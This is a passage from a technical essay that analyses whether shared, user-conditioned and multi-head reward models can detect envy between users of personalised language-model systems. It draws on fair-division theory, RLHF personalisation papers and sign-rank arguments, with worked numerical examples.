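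Fleurbaey and colleagues then work out how much more information a rule needs. An acceptable rule exists if rules can also use the rates at which people would trade one good for another, given what they have. That rule is the envy-free market with equal budgets and common prices, but it can select several allocations that people don't find equally good. Avoiding this requires information about which of the available bundles each person considers exactly as good as their own. Even that isn't enough to rank all allocations completely while satisfying weak Pareto and anonymity, so Varian's explanation is partly right.

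Fleurbaey and colleagues mention no-envy only as the origin of the field, and none of these theorems has it as a condition. But their first result implies that a rule selecting exactly the envy-free allocations must violate independence, because which allocations are envy-free depends on what people prefer.

The example with M shows where the violation comes from. One allocation gives S to Ana and L to Ben, and another gives M to both. Each user is indifferent between their own shares in these two allocations, whether Ana rates L at 3 or at 9. Ana receives L in neither allocation, so under independence her rating of L is irrelevant, even though whether she envies Ben depends on it.

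No published source seems to extend the theorems to reward models, and the theorems alone don't justify doing so. Independence forbids an evaluator to use information that it may well have, whereas a shared reward model has no information about whose judgement it is predicting. The economic results do show that a check for envy needs each user's opinion of responses that went to other people. Whether a shared score could supply those opinions needs a separate derivation.

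### A table with identical rows

A shared reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y). If all users asked the same question x, the entry in row i and column j of the evaluation table is r(x, y_j), whoever user i is. All the rows are therefore identical, and the predicted envy gap of user i towards user j is

r(x, y_j) − r(x, y_i).

User j's gap towards i is i's gap towards j with the opposite sign, so the model can never show two users envying each other. It shows no envy only if all the scores are equal. If 1,000 users have 1,000 different scores, it shows envy in exactly half of the 999,000 ordered pairs, however well or badly the system has served them.

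With one score per response, an auditor who measures the degree of envy is measuring how unequal the scores are. Each user's largest gap is the highest score minus their own, so the average of these gaps is the highest score minus the mean score. If the auditor allows a tolerance ε, the check passes whenever the highest and lowest scores differ by no more than ε.

If the reward model has learned the average of Ana's and Ben's original ratings, it scores S at (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and L at (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5.

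| Ana receives | Ben receives | True envy | Envy according to the shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | L | none | Ben envies Ana by 0.5 |
| S | S | none | none |
| L | L | none | none |
| L | S | Ana by 5, Ben by 4 | Ana envies Ben by 0.5 |

The first row is a false alarm because both users have their favourite answer, and Ben would lose 4 points by taking Ana's. In the last row, the auditor misses all of Ben's envy and detects only a tenth of Ana's.

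Raising the tolerance doesn't help. At 0.5 or more, the auditor finds no envy in any row, and below 0.5, it flags the best allocation along with the worst. Better estimates of the averages wouldn't help either. Whatever scores the model gives S and L, either the first and last rows each contain one envious user, with the same gap, or neither row contains any. A shared score therefore can't distinguish the allocation in which both users have what they want from the one in which each has what the other wants.

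This derivation assumes that everyone asked the same question. When users with different questions swap policies, a shared model scores two answers to Ana's prompt in her row and two answers to Ben's prompt in his, so the rows can differ. If Ana asks about taxes and Ben asks for a limerick, and each user's policy is worse at that task than the other's, the model can show both users envying each other. But the comparison still uses one standard for everybody. The auditor learns whether a typical annotator would prefer the other policy's answer to Ana's question, which may not be what Ana prefers.

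A shared score is therefore useful where users agree. If everyone prefers answers without mistakes, and the system makes more mistakes for some users than for others, a shared model that detects mistakes will also detect the envy. The shared score fails where tastes differ, and the purpose of personalisation is to serve different tastes.

### What pooled choices teach a single score

The scores of 6 and 5.5 came from averaging ratings, but developers usually train reward models on choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what such a model learns when the annotators disagree. They call anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the model "hidden context", and the annotator's identity is one example. They prove that the learned scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a quantity named after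 a voting rule:

B(y) = the average, over all responses y′, of P(y preferred to y′).

Here P is the share of all pooled choices between y and y′ that go to y. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. In that result, responses that appear more often in the data get more weight in the average.

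In the example with S and L, suppose Ana and Ben supply the same number of choices and always pick the response they rate higher. Each response then wins half the time, and the model gives both the same score. An auditor who used these scores would find no envy in any of the four allocations, including the one in which Ana and Ben envy each other.

If the two users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, S wins with probability (0.993 + 0.018)/2 ≈ 0.506. The best-fitting scores differ by about 0.02, whereas the averaged ratings differ by 0.5. Two users with strong, opposite preferences therefore have the same effect on the model as one user who hardly cares.

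A Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which half the users rate three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half rate them at 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally common, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second in the Borda order. If each half receives its favourite response, nobody envies anyone. But an auditor who relied on the Borda order would conclude from the 2% data that the first half envies the second, and from the 4% data that the second half envies the first.

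To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of groups with different political leanings from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of 1,519 questions (about 20%), changing how often each option appears in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking. These are estimated preferences over survey options, so the share may be quite different for chatbot responses.

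Pooling can also favour a response that few people want. In another of their examples, one-third of users rate long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, one-third rate them at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest rate them at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both average 4/3, and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons against each of the others. If the system gives each user the length they like best, no one envies anyone else, but the shared score makes everyone with a long or short summary appear to envy those with a medium one.

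The errors can fall mainly on a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Pooling the feedback lowers the score of answers that mention the grants, although a few students depend on this aid. Suppose the system mentions the grants to a high-income student and leaves them out for a low-income student. Each would prefer the other's answer, but the shared score shows only the high-income student's envy, even though the low-income student's is more serious.

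Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm that sees only anonymous choices can always rank responses correctly by average rating, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. For example, if Ben rated S at 2 instead of 4, he would still choose L, so the data would be the same. But the average for S would fall from 6 to 5, which is below L's 5.5. This example assumes that users always choose the response they rate higher. Shirali and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the probability of a choice can vary continuously with the difference in ratings.

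The learned order matches the average ratings if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, under a mild further condition. Random errors of judgement can meet these requirements, but differences in taste usually don't. For example, Ana rates S 2 points above the average and L 2.5 below it, while Ben rates S 2 points below and L 2.5 above, so a user's deviation on one response reveals their deviation on the other.

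The learned order may still be close to the average. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of users, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained a reward model on their anonymous choices. The model, based on the open language model Llama-3-8B, agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Using only labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. But even a model that matched the average perfectly would give all three types identical rows.

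Pooling also removes the link between users and choices, which is a bigger problem for an envy check. Suppose Ana and Ben swap tastes, so that Ana now prefers L and Ben prefers S. If they supply equally many choices, the pooled data stay the same. But if Ana still receives S and Ben still receives L, each now envies the other, when neither did before. No published source seems to make this argument about envy. It is more general than the derivation from identical rows because it applies to any model trained only on the pooled choices, regardless of the model's flexibility or the dataset's size, unless the prompts reveal who is judging.

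A little information about annotators can help with tasks other than detecting envy. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who knows which pairs of choices came from the same unnamed person can learn how much people disagree about two responses. They use this to bring a single policy closer to the average reward. Detecting envy also requires knowing who is on which side of the disagreement.

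### Equalising scores is a different aim

A shared score shows no envy only when all scores are equal, so a developer who tried to eliminate the apparent envy would equalise scores, which can create real envy. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer L, but Ben scores more harshly. Ana rates L at 9 and S at 3, and Ben rates L at 4 and S at 2. Giving L to both is best for each of them and envy-free, but their scores are 9 and 4. To equalise the scores without lowering Ben's, the system must bring Ana's down to 4, for example by giving her L one time in six and S otherwise (9/6 + 3 × 5/6 = 4). Ben gains nothing from this, and Ana now envies him by 5 points.

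Do and colleagues ran this comparison on their simulated Last.fm and MovieLens preferences. One set of policies maximised each user's utility, and the other maximised total utility minus a penalty that grew as users' utilities moved away from the mean. They gave both methods the simulated true preferences, so errors in learning what users like could not affect the results.

| | Last.fm, equalised | Last.fm, unconstrained | MovieLens, equalised | MovieLens, unconstrained |
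|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1,552 | 1,726 | 1,671 | 1,761 |
| Average envy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Users with envy above 0.05 | 61% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Equalising reduced total utility by about 10% on Last.fm and 5% on MovieLens. The zeros were certain in advance, since each unconstrained policy is the best possible for its user. The 61% and 13% figures are good evidence that equalising can create widespread envy, though the amounts depend on the strength of the penalty and on the simulated preferences.

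*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward unfairness" as a collective term for the biases in reward scores. It treats rewards as a resource to allocate and balances utility against fairness in their distribution, so that one method can reduce many biases without a special correction for each. Reducing these biases is worthwhile, but any criterion that depends only on how rewards are distributed fails on the equal-levels example, because a list of rewards contains no cross-evaluations.

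Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, compare demographic groups. Their method, FARO, adds a fairness constraint to the training of the reward model. The constraint concerns the probability that the model assigns to the choice people actually made, and it comes in three versions:

- Demographic parity: the average probability must be about the same for every group, such as men and women.
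- Equalised odds: the same must hold separately for the pairs that the model ranks correctly and the pairs that it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness: the averages must match among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age.

The method does reduce stereotyping. The demographic-parity version lowered the bias score of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, from 14.7 to 6.8 on a benchmark of ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

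None of the three constraints compares the answers that different users receive. Suppose two groups each contain equal numbers of people with Ana's tastes and people with Ben's. A shared score then fits both groups equally well and satisfies all three constraints, no matter who receives which answer.

If everyone in one group has Ana's tastes and everyone in the other has Ben's, demographic parity exposes a problem. With S at 6 and L at 5.5, the model gives the first group's choice a probability of 0.62 and the second group's 0.38. But a shared model can make these probabilities equal only by giving S and L the same score, and it would then show no envy in any allocation.

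Choi and colleagues also describe a version of the reward model that takes demographic attributes as inputs. This model could score S higher for one group and L higher for the other, so the two groups would have different rows in the evaluation table. But two members of the same group who asked the same question would still have identical rows, even if one had Ana's tastes and the other had Ben's.

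## Reward models conditioned on the user

A user-conditioned reward model takes the individual user as an input, not just a demographic group. It outputs a single number, r(x, y, i), which predicts how user i would evaluate response y to prompt x. For detecting envy, it is enough that this number can change when the user changes and the response stays the same.

### Filling the table row by row

Suppose the system has given Ana the long answer L and Ben the short answer S, and a user-conditioned model has learned both users' tastes exactly. The auditor uses the model to score both answers, first with Ana as the user and then with Ben.

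| User input | Score of Ana's answer (L) | Score of Ben's answer (S) | Envy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Choices reveal only differences between ratings, so the user-conditioned model recovers the gaps between the original ratings but not the ratings themselves. Its scores show that Ana and Ben envy each other, which a shared model's scores do not show.

In general, the auditor keeps user i fixed and scores what each of the n users received. These scores, r(x, y_1, i), …, r(x, y_n, i), are row i of the table. If the users asked different questions, the auditor instead runs each user's policy on i's own prompts and scores the answers. To test whether Ana envies Ben this way, the auditor gives Ben's profile to the system that writes the answer and Ana's to the reward model that evaluates it. An auditor who gave Ben's profile to both would learn how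 much Ben likes the answer, which doesn't help determine whether Ana envies him.

The only change to the Bradley-Terry loss is that both scores now depend on the user i, so developers only have to record who made each choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that developers often already have this information. With this record, the data would change if Ana and Ben swapped tastes.

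Each user's scores have their own scale as well as their own order. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) warn that the learned scores may cover very different ranges for different users. This doesn't affect an exact envy check, which only compares scores for the same user, but it does affect a check that ignores differences below a fixed tolerance. Poddar and colleagues adjust the scores to a similar range to improve reinforcement learning, but that doesn't make a one-point difference mean the same to every user.

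### Telling the model who is judging

The simplest user input is an identifier. In Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, the model learns an embedding for each identifier, a block of numbers that it processes like a few extra words before the prompt. One version writes user i's embedding as e_0 + o_i, where e_0 is shared by all users and o_i is specific to user i. Another version combines a small set of shared embeddings in different proportions for each user, so that one user's data informs predictions for others with similar tastes.

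Li and colleagues use the embeddings to train a personalised language model directly, without a separate reward model. An auditor can still obtain a score from it. Let π_0 be the language model before this training, π the personalised model and τ a constant set by the developer. The standard result for direct preference optimisation, with the user added as an input, gives

r(x, y, i) = τ log [π(y | x, i) / π_0(y | x)] + c(x, i).

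The auditor can't easily compute the offset c(x, i), but it cancels in a policy swap.

A new user has no embedding of their own, so the model uses e_0 instead. Two new users who have given no information about themselves therefore have identical rows, and the check treats them as it would under a shared model.

Variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues' method, works for new users without retraining. An encoder reads a set of choices by one user and outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes. A decoder then computes the reward r(x, y, z). Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over users:

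E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − w · KL(q(z | i's choices) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is high when z helps to predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from a standard normal distribution shared by all users. This penalty, whose strength is set by w, keeps the encoder from memorising a few noisy choices. The encoder's output also indicates uncertainty about the user. An auditor could draw z from q a hundred times and count how many draws show envy. Envy in 95 draws would be much stronger evidence than envy in 55.

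The user input can also be ordinary text. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) first ask a language model to guess which of two responses a user preferred and to explain why. They discard the explanations that led to wrong guesses and select the set that best predicts other choices by the same user. The language model uses this set to write a persona, a short description of the user's tastes. They then add the persona and a few informative examples to the prompt of a language model that acts as judge, or to the input of a reward model.

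Users can read and correct a persona, though a readable profile is also a privacy risk. The accuracy of personas is modest so far. PRISM, an international dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, includes participants' own statements of what they want from one. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona matched such a statement. With their largest model, 56.1% of personas matched the right person's statement, and 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen person's. Much of what the personas contain must therefore apply to many users.

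*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) puts the user's labelled pairs directly into the input of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, without summarizing them first. The transformer infers the user's tastes from these examples each time it makes a prediction. The paper's main theorem is that choices alone may not be enough to infer those tastes. The theorem assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the transformer has one simplified layer, which averages the examples and applies a fixed linear transformation to the result. Because the average depends nonlinearly on the user's weights, no single linear transformation can recover the weights of every possible user, even from unlimited examples.

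The theorem is about predicted probabilities, and a model with wrong probabilities may still rank responses correctly. In simulations, however, the rankings also got worse when new users came from a different population than the training users. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% for the simplified layer and from 92.5% to 69.4% for GPT-2, a small standard language model.

Sun, Xu and Wei respond by recording how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when the options differ more. If the two choices count as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in reward. With response times, accuracy on the unfamiliar simulated users rose to 89.1% and 87.5%. In an experiment where 42 people chose between foods, accuracy on held-out participants rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had sixteen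 examples from them.

Response times could also help an auditor who wants to use a tolerance, since they carry information about the size of the envy gap. But they are harder to interpret for chatbot answers than for food, because a longer answer takes longer to read no matter how strong the preference is. The theory also averages response times over many people with the same tastes, so an operator would first have to identify those people.

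### When the model ignores the user

A reward model that is given a user input may not use it. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that variational preference learning can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same distribution for every user, the penalty falls to zero, and the decoder predicts choices from the text alone. Kim and Kim suggest that this happens because choices between complex texts are a noisy guide to anyone's tastes, and because the decoder can already predict choices fairly well from the prompt and response. After a collapse, all rows of the evaluation table are identical again.

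They compared the method with a shared reward model on simulated users. In the Pets dataset, the responses describe four animals. All users like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. In the UF-P datasets, GPT-4 scored responses to many prompts on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, and each simulated user chooses by one criterion. UF-P-2 has two types of user and UF-P-4 has four. The figures below are accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B.

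| | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

On UF-P-4, the variational method collapsed at every penalty strength that Kim and Kim tried, and its accuracy was about the same as the shared model's. On UF-P-2, about 91% of the numbers in the latent variable varied between users, but accuracy was still almost the same as without them. An encoder can therefore distinguish users without helping the model predict their choices.

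Kim and Kim test for collapse by creating a fictitious opposite of each user, with every choice reversed. A collapsed encoder gives the user and the opposite the same output. In a run that had not collapsed, the mean of the encoder's output distribution changed sign and its spread stayed the same. Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, trains the encoder to produce this pattern by adding a loss that pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the two spreads alike.

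Two further changes make the latent variable more useful. A series of transformations turns the normal distribution into a more flexible one, treating information that reverses with the user's choices separately from information that doesn't. The decoder also gives the latent variable more weight when it contains a clear signal about the user. The method never collapsed in the reported tests and added less than 2% to the training time. On UF-P-4, it was about five percentage points more accurate than the shared model, but it still predicted more than a third of the choices wrongly.

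An auditor can look for collapse by scoring the same pairs of answers with different user inputs and counting how often the order changes. Checking only whether the scores change is not enough, because a model trained on ratings might learn only that some people rate more harshly than others, so that r(x, y, i) = s(x, y) + b(i). Its scores would differ between users, but every envy gap would be s(x, y_j) − s(x, y_i), as in a shared model. Counting order changes can show that the model uses the user input, but not whether it does so correctly. No published source seems to propose this test for an envy check.

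Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can detect envy. Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark from the choices of 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept mainly pairs on which five automated judges disagreed. On the PRISM part, with Llama-3.1-8B, variational preference learning reached 58.2% accuracy and a judge given personas and examples reached 55.2%. A shared reward model they trained on the same kind of data reached 64.3%, or 63.1% with personas added.

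The comparison shows that a developer who picks the most accurate model may end up with one that gives every user the same row. It doesn't show that personalisation is useless, because the shared model had much more training data.

### Answers the user has never judged

The model usually has the least evidence about the entries that matter most for envy. Ana's data are her choices between answers the system showed her. As the system learns that she likes short answers, it shows her fewer long ones, so her data contain less and less about the kind of answer Ben receives. To predict her opinion of Ben's answer, the model must rely on other users' choices or extrapolate from her own.

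In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a personalised model extrapolated users' preferences beyond its training data. Ten simulated annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts; seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the model wrote empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct extrapolation, and it is correct under the simulated rule, because no summary is shorter than an empty one.

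A real person who likes short summaries would not want an empty one. But if every summary they choose between contains some text, this person and the simulated annotator could make the same choices, so the data can't distinguish them. A reward model that extended the preference for shorter summaries to empty ones would wrongly predict that the real person envies anyone who received an empty reply.

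Published accuracy figures are of little help with this problem, because the test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. Sun, Xu and Wei test their method on unfamiliar cases, but those cases combine new users with familiar responses. The most reliable remedy is to show users some answers the system wrote for others and record which they choose.

### Users with rare preferences

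Even when the training data cover the right kinds of response, a model can learn common tastes better than rare ones. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two datasets with simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users judges responses by their own weighting of ten existing reward models. *PAFO* counts the 15 users whose choices agree least with everyone else's as the minority. In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five styles. The majority are the users who prefer the academic style (60%) or the business style (25%). The other three styles have 5% each.

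| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 87.88% | 56.67% | 78.76% | 31.47% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.71% | 50.33% | 77.18% | 30.91% |
| P-RLHF | 89.29% | 70.33% | 78.40% | 69.67% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority data | 90.12% | 73.33% | 76.38% | 72.73% |
| PAFO | 91.06% | 75.00% | 78.72% | 74.47% |

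On Personal-LLM, variational preference learning did no better than chance for minority users. On DSP its accuracy for them was 31%, much worse than chance. In each DSP test, the model should score an answer in the user's own style above one in another style, chosen at random from the remaining four. If a model ranks the academic and business styles above the other three for everybody, a minority user's own style loses to both majority styles and, on average, beats one of the two other minority styles. The model would then be right 25% of the time. The observed 31% is close to this and to the shared model's result, which suggests that the variational method made little use of the user input.

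PAFO trains a specialist model for each group and then combines them into one. It starts with a model trained on everyone, which mostly reflects majority tastes, and continues training a separate copy on each minority group's data. The final model learns from the recorded choices and also learns to match the score difference that the specialist for the user's group gives each training pair. It needs group labels only during training. Afterwards, it receives an embedding of the user and some of their past choices.

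PAFO improved minority accuracy over P-RLHF by almost five points on both datasets without lowering majority accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on minority data in the final stage, minority accuracy rose further, to 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP, but majority accuracy fell to 74.47% and 49.41%. The minority's choices therefore contain enough information to predict them fairly well, but much of that information is lost when one model must serve everyone.

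PAFO's advantage over giving minority data more weight is small. On Personal-LLM, 15 minority users with 20 test pairs each make 300 pairs, so the difference between 75.00% and 73.33% is five pairs. The Personal-LLM tests are also easier than a typical envy check, because each pair contains the best and worst of eight responses by the user's standard. DSP is closer to what an auditor needs, because it compares an answer in the user's preferred style with one that a personalised system might have written for someone else.

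In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user who prefers a literary style chooses a rhyming answer to a question about job hunting over a conventional one. The P-RLHF model is confidently wrong, scoring the rhyming answer 3.77 points below the other, which means a probability of about 2% that the user would choose it. PAFO scores it 0.66 points above, which means a probability of about 66%.

If this user had received the rhyming answer and another user the conventional one, a check with the P-RLHF model would have found strong envy where there was none. With the answers swapped, it would have missed real envy. Ignoring small gaps would not prevent these mistakes, because the false gap is large.

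### How errors add up over many comparisons

A user passes an envy check only if the model finds no envy in any comparison with another user's answer. Suppose a user envies nobody, and the model compares their answer with those of ten others. If each comparison is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false report of envy is 1 − p¹⁰, which is about 61% when p is 91%.

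| Accuracy per comparison | Chance of wrongly flagging an unenvious user (10 comparisons) |
|---|---|
| 91% (PAFO, Personal-LLM majority) | 61% |
| 75% (PAFO, Personal-LLM minority) | 94% |
| 99.5% | 5% |

A flag is therefore weak evidence of envy. Suppose one user in ten envies exactly one of the ten others. If the model judges each comparison with 91% accuracy, it flags about 96% of the envious users but also 61% of users who envy no one, so only about 15% of flagged users are envious. With 999 comparisons per user, a model with 99.9% accuracy would still wrongly flag 63% of users who envy no one.

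Limits on the share of failing pairs are less sensitive to such errors. If no user envies another, a model with 91% accuracy will falsely detect envy in about 9% of pairs, which narrowly satisfies Balcan and Noothigattu's condition with α = 0.1. At 75% accuracy, it will detect envy in 25% of pairs, and the system will fail the condition.

Real errors are not independent, partly because all of a user's comparisons use the same score for that user's own answer. If the model scores Ana's answer too low, all her envy gaps become too large. Suppose that the errors in individual scores are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, and that her ten true gaps are the same. The errors in any two of her gaps then have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of wrongly flagging her falls from 61% to about 38% at 91% accuracy, and from 94% to about 69% at 75%.

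The model can also misjudge a user's tastes as a whole. Suppose it orders every pair correctly for three-quarters of users and reverses every pair for the rest. Its accuracy is again 75%, but if nobody is envious, it wrongly flags 25% of users instead of 94%. Each flagged user appears to envy all ten others, and if one really did envy all ten, the model would report no envy for that user.

The DSP results suggest errors of this kind, since random mistakes would not push accuracy far below 50%. These errors affect people with the same unusual tastes as a group, and scoring more comparisons with the same model would repeat them.

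Accuracy on real people's choices needs a separate correction, because people don't always choose the response they usually prefer. If a user's true gap between two responses is 1.1, a model that always gets the sign right will match only 75% of the recorded choices. The 58% that Ryan and colleagues report for variational preference learning may therefore understate how often it orders two responses correctly. An auditor would have to ask the same people about the same pairs more than once to find out by how much.

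## Several reward scores weighted by each user

Some user-conditioned reward models keep the response and the user apart until the last step. The model first gives each response several scores, one from each reward head, and these scores are the same for everybody. It then combines them with weights that belong to one user. With d heads,

r(x, y, i) = w_i · φ(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_id φ_d(x, y),

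where φ(x, y) lists the head scores of response y to prompt x, and w_i lists user i's weights.

### The weighted envy gap

If all users asked the same question, user i's envy gap towards user j is

w_i · φ(x, y_j) − w_i · φ(x, y_i) = w_i · (φ(x, y_j) − φ(x, y_i)).

Two heads, one for brevity and one for detail, are enough to reproduce Ana's and Ben's ratings.

| | Brevity head | Detail head | Ana's score, weights (4, 1.5) | Ben's score, weights (2, 4) |
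|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| L | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

If Ana has L and Ben has S, the difference for Ana is φ(S) − φ(L) = (2, −2), and her gap is 4 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = 5. For Ben, the difference is (−2, 2), and his gap is −2 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 4. The sign of Ana's gap depends only on the ratio between her weights.

In a policy swap, the auditor averages each head's scores for each policy on user i's prompts, then applies i's weights to the differences between the two policies' averages.

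The separation also saves computing. If 1,000 users ask the same question, a model that reads the user and the response together has to run a million times to fill a table with every user's score for every response. With weighted heads, the network runs once for each of the 1,000 responses, and the remaining work is multiplication and addition.

### What the heads show without the weights

Suppose the system also writes a long but vague answer V, with head scores (0, 1). A user who received V envies anyone who received L, because L scores the same on brevity and higher on detail. Ana's gap is 1.5 and Ben's is 4, but the auditor can tell that both are positive without knowing either number.

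Suppose every user gives every head a positive weight. If j's response scores at least as high as i's on every head and higher on at least one, the gap is positive and i envies j whatever the weights. If j's response is never ahead on any head, i does not envy j. In all other cases, j's response is ahead on one head and behind on another, so whether i envies j depends on i's weights. User i envies j if nearly all the weight is on a head where j's response is ahead, but not if it is on one where j's response is behind. S and L are such a case. For a user with L and weights (a, b), the gap towards someone with S is 2a − 2b, so the user envies that person only if a is larger than b.

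If the heads are treated as goods, this is what Thomson calls no-domination, which requires that nobody receive at least as much of every good as someone else and more of at least one. He sees a practical merit in being able to verify it without knowing preferences, but calls it very weak. No-envy implies no-domination when people always want more of each good, but no-domination doesn't imply no-envy. Giving Ana L and Ben S satisfies no-domination, although both are envious. Giving S to one user and L to another also satisfies it if both have Ben's tastes, even though one is at 4 and the other at 8.

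The criterion settles fewer pairs of responses as developers add heads. If two responses are equally likely to lead on each head, and the heads are independent, the chance that one leads on all d heads is 2^(1−d). That is 50% with two heads, about 0.2% with ten, and less than one in two billion with 32. Real heads are correlated, since a careless answer tends to do badly on several, so domination should be more common than this. But with enough heads to describe many tastes, the criterion will still leave most pairs undecided.

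Some knowledge of tastes makes it possible to detect inequalities that no-domination misses. Thomson describes a proposal by the philosopher Philippe van Parijs that rules out an allocation only when everyone prefers one person's bundle to another's. If all users weighted detail above brevity, this test would rule out giving one user S and another L, which no-domination allows. With both Ana and Ben present, it would not rule this out, because they disagree about whether S or L is better.

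A user's past choices further narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose Ben once chose L over S, so his weight b on detail must exceed his weight a on brevity. He now receives a response with head scores (1, 0.5), and Ana receives L. L is less brief and more detailed than Ben's response, so no-domination doesn't determine whether he envies her. But Ben's gap is 1.5b − a, which is positive whenever b exceeds a, so his one earlier choice is enough to show that he does. Real choices are noisy, so an auditor would want several before relying on this inference.

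The argument from domination fails if some weights are negative, and training does not guarantee positive ones. Suppose the second head measures lack of detail, with a score of −2 for L and 0 for S, and the users' weights on it are −1.5 and −4. All the ratings stay the same, but S now scores higher than L on both heads, so an auditor who assumed positive weights would wrongly conclude that Ben prefers S. The test therefore suits heads that developers define and whose direction everyone agrees on, such as factual accuracy. For heads that a model learns from choices, an auditor first needs to check that the weights are positive.

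### How many heads a pattern of envy requires

With one head and positive weights, all users rank responses in the same order. The weights change the gaps between scores, but the model detects no more disagreement than a shared reward model does. Negative weights allow only one other order, the reverse.

Two heads allow more rankings, but still few. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and each pair changes order at most once as a user's weight moves gradually from brevity to detail. Users with positive weights can therefore have at most 46 different rankings, out of 3,628,800 possible ones.

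The missing tastes include some common ones, such as a preference for medium-length answers. Let M be a medium-length answer with head scores (1, 1). A user with weights (a, b) gives it a + b, which is halfway between 2a for S and 2b for L, so no weights make M a clear favourite. If someone who likes M best receives it, the model will wrongly indicate that they envy the people with S or the people with L, unless a = b. A third head for medium length would solve the problem, as would higher head scores for M, such as (1.5, 1.5).

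Computer scientists have studied a general version of this question. Suppose a table has a plus where user i envies user j and a minus elsewhere. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) defines the table's sign rank as the smallest number of dimensions in which each row and each column can have a vector such that the inner product of row i's vector and column j's vector always has the same sign as the entry for i and j.

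No published source seems to apply sign rank to envy, but the argument is short. User i's gap towards j is w_i · φ(x, y_j) − t_i, where t_i is i's evaluation of their own response. Subtracting t_i is equivalent to adding one head that scores every response 1 and giving it weight −t_i for user i. (Raising each t_i by a tiny amount makes ties count as no envy.) A model with d heads can therefore produce only tables with a sign rank of at most d + 1, so a table with sign rank s needs at least s − 1 heads. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) takes the same step for search engines, where each query has its own threshold between relevant and irrelevant documents.

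An envy-free system has a table with only minus signs, which one dimension can reproduce. If the signs are instead random, the sign rank grows in proportion to the number of users, according to *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015). Allowing some errors does not reduce this much. Bindua and colleagues show that an n × n random table almost always needs on the order of n/log² n dimensions even if the model may get a fixed share of each row wrong, as long as that share is below one half. Allowing errors helps more with some structured tables. The Hadamard table with 2^m rows and columns needs at least 2^(m/2) dimensions for an exact match, but far fewer when errors are allowed.

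People's tastes are not random, and using a small number of heads assumes they have a certain structure. Bindua and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a 2005 result that a table with sign rank s must contain a block of equal signs spanning at least 1/2^(s+1) of the rows and at least 1/2^(s+1) of the columns. For two heads, the share is one sixteenth. Among 1,000 users, there must then be at least 62 users and 62 responses such that either all of these users envy the recipients of all of these responses, or none of them envies any of these recipients.

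#### Few envied users, small margins

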